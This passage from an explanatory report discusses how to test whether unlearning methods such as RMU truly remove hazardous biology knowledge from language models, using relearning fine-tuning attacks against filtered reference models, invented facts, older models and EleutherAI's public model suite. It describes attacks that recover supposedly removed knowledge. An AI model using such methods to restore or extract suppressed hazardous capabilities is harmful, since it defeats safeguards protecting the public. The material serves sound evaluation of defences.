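| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% | 0.0003 |
| 1,030 million | 20.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.6% | 0.001 |
| 1,816 million | 36.3 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.7% | 0.0005 |

Training all four kinds of model at all six sizes takes about a tenth of the compute needed to train one model with 6.9 billion weights. Rathi and Radford trained the models with up to 521 million weights on two GPUs and the two largest sizes on eight.

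The best learning rate for the attack varies with model size but follows no clear trend, so a tester can't find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Each size needs its own proper search. That search is a small share of the total compute at these scales, but it would not be small for a commercial model.

As the models grew, an attacker needed a smaller share of the original pretraining compute to bring any of them back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. This share fell faster for RMU than for any of the filtered models, so RMU's relearning ratio got worse with size. At 1.8 billion weights, the largest size, the ratio reached the values given earlier, from 0.67 to 0.08 depending on the reference. Rathi and Radford state the multiples only for this size and plot the rest.

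A tester who had stopped at 61 million weights would therefore have been too optimistic about RMU. Testing at several small sizes would have shown the direction of the trend. The tester could then have treated the ratio at the largest size tested as an upper limit for larger models, provided the trend continued. Rathi and Radford want experiments on models larger than 7 billion weights.

Some of RMU's decline could come from the way they applied it. They ran RMU for 1,000 steps at every model size, although the largest model had trained on 30 times as many tokens as the smallest. They chose 1,000 because the loss on medical text had stopped rising long before then. More steps would probably have changed the loss little but might have made relearning slower.

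*DETER* is a harder case for extrapolation. A power law fitted to its advantage over document filtering at 113 and 224 million weights predicts a ratio of about 6 at 521 million, but the measured ratio was 13.5. The RMU models in the same study stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 times the reference at every size, so small models would have predicted that result well, though Glarou and Jaggi ran RMU on models that were already filtered.

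Small references can also differ qualitatively from large ones. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did noticeably worse on small token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. A small reference may thus lack even a rough representation of what counts as medicine, while a large one has learned it from the remaining text. If that representation helps a model learn medicine later, a small reference will learn it too slowly to stand in for a large one.

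The biggest problem is how far the ratio has to be extrapolated. The six sizes span a factor of about 900 in compute, and a run of 10²⁶ operations uses 250,000 times as much as the largest of them. A ratio from small models is decent evidence about a model ten times the size, but closer to a guess for a commercial model.

### Facts that no corpus contains

Testing with invented facts avoids the need to pretrain a reference model. In Deeb and Roger's test with random birthdays, the reference was Llama 3 8B as Meta released it, with no further training. TOFU's reference takes one short fine-tuning run.

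Such a reference is also cleaner than any filtered model. No classifier has to find the target text, so none of it leaks through and no neighbouring knowledge is lost. Both L and G in the earlier formula are therefore zero. The unfiltered model and the reference share almost all of their training, so differences between them come from the invented facts or the short fine-tuning that taught them.

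The weakness, described earlier, is that unlearning seems to remove facts from a short fine-tuning run more easily than facts from pretraining.

A plausible reason is that the two kinds of fact are learned differently. The founding year of the World Health Organization appears in many documents throughout pretraining, in different words and alongside different facts. An invented birthday appears only in one small dataset, which the model trains on for a few passes after the rest of the network has settled. Gradient ascent on similar sentences may then just undo that recent change to the weights, whereas it has no such way to restore them to their state before the model learned about the WHO.

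Results on invented facts are therefore more informative when a defence fails than when it passes, because invented facts should be easier to remove. RMU left the birthdays recoverable, and it did no better on knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers who claim to have removed knowledge test their methods on information learned in pretraining.

As a compromise, the tester could put the invented facts into the annealing data. O'Brien and colleagues' annealing stage starts from the same learning rate as their pretraining, 0.0003, which is 15 times the rate of their fine-tuning attack, and the facts could appear in many documents among billions of ordinary tokens. The tester would run annealing twice from the same pretrained model, once with the invented documents and once without. The reference would take 1,400 GPU-hours, about a tenth of a full run. O'Brien and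 colleagues have already mixed false biology papers into this stage, which shows that documents can be added this way. It is not known whether a model stores facts from annealing the way it stores facts from pretraining, and finding out would take a reference that needs a full training run.

### Older models

A model's training data end at a cutoff date. An older model was not trained on text about events after its cutoff, so it can serve as a reference for them without anyone having to train a new model. For example, a developer could make its current model forget the events of one year and compare it with the previous model, whose data ended before that year began.

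An older model can serve as the reference in a relearning test, with the advantage that the newer model learned the target facts in real pretraining. But successive models from one company usually differ in size, data and training recipe. The newer model may learn everything faster, including facts that neither model has seen, and the ratio would then fall below 1 even if it retained no hidden knowledge of the target facts. Fine-tuning both models on events that happened after both training cutoffs would show how large this effect is.

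Reported cutoffs are approximate too, and a company may fine-tune a model on text newer than its pretraining data. Facts from the last few months before a cutoff tend to be scarce in the corpus because people have had little time to write about them. The model may know them only superficially, which is the same problem that invented facts have.

Using an older model mostly fails for hazardous knowledge, because much of the virology that worries developers has been in print for decades, and no useful language model has a cutoff that early. A cutoff could work for a specific recent discovery, such as a newly published laboratory method. The older model's training data would include the work that led up to the discovery but not the discovery itself, a separation that is very hard to make with filters.

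### Reusing the public models

One good set of references already exists. EleutherAI offers the 18 models from O'Brien and colleagues' project for download, so a tester can apply any unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered ones. Attacking the defended model, the unfiltered model and one reference at five learning rates each would take 15 runs of 34 GPU-hours, or 510 GPU-hours, which is about 3% of the compute needed to pretrain one new reference.

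The tester should use the models that have been through annealing. The next table compares the unfiltered and strongly filtered models before and after annealing, on the two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio.

| Stage | Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Choices shown | 38.3% | 33.3% | 5.0 points |
| Pretraining only | Choices hidden | 36.1% | 25.7% | 10.4 points |
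| After annealing | Choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 7.6 points |
| After annealing | Choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 11.9 points |

A relearning test relies on this gap as its signal, and annealing, which uses a high share of scientific papers, widens it on both tests.

The copies saved during training let a tester apply the same defence to the unfiltered model at several points in its pretraining and compare each result with the filtered model at the same point. No other public set of models of this size allows this. The comparison would show whether knowledge becomes harder to remove the longer a model trains, without any new pretraining. Starting a new model from one of these copies is less convenient, because nobody can resume the training exactly without the optimiser states, which record the recent history of the weight changes. EleutherAI's model card describes these as still being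 uploaded.

The suite is more useful for evaluating unlearning methods than for evaluating particular products. A developer who wants to know whether its own model has lost its knowledge of virology can't use EleutherAI's filtered model as the reference, because the two models differ in almost everything else. But the developer can test the same defence on EleutherAI's unfiltered model. If the defence fails there, it would be hard to argue that it works on the product.

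Someone who needs a reference model for another subject has to pay for the pretraining, but can start from the project's published code and training data. They would still have to build a new blocklist and a new classifier. For biosecurity, the researchers started with thousands of expert-labelled papers, and few subjects have a collection like that.

### What developers disclose

Several companies have filtered hazardous material out of their pretraining data, so in principle they already have one model of the pair. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety measures, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues, in their announcement of the models, give the model card of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, as an example, and add that none of the providers who report filtering describe how they did it.

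They wrote this in 2025, and later model cards may go further. Without knowing the filtering method, an outsider can't estimate how much of the target knowledge got through the filter or how much ordinary biology the filter removed. A company's statement that it filtered its data doesn't even show that filtering reduced what the model knows, because showing that requires a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

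Anthropic published a comparison of this kind in 2025. It used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information from pretraining data, then pretrained models from scratch on what remained. At a medium model size, the score on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. Each score is uncertain by 0.4 points, so the drop is real. Some of the remaining two-thirds may come from leakage and some from test-taking shortcuts, as in O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice results.

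This was a research experiment, and the figures are exam scores. There seems to be no published comparison of a commercial model with an unfiltered twin, although one could exist among the many model cards that companies release. The likely reasons are that the twin would cost as much as the product and that publishing its weights would release the knowledge the company had removed.

A company could keep the twin on its own servers instead of publishing the weights. It could apply its unlearning method to the twin, run the relearning attack on both the result and the filtered product, and release the token counts, a description of the filter, and the score at which it counted the attack as successful. Outsiders would have to trust the measurements of the company or an auditor, but they would at least have figures to question.
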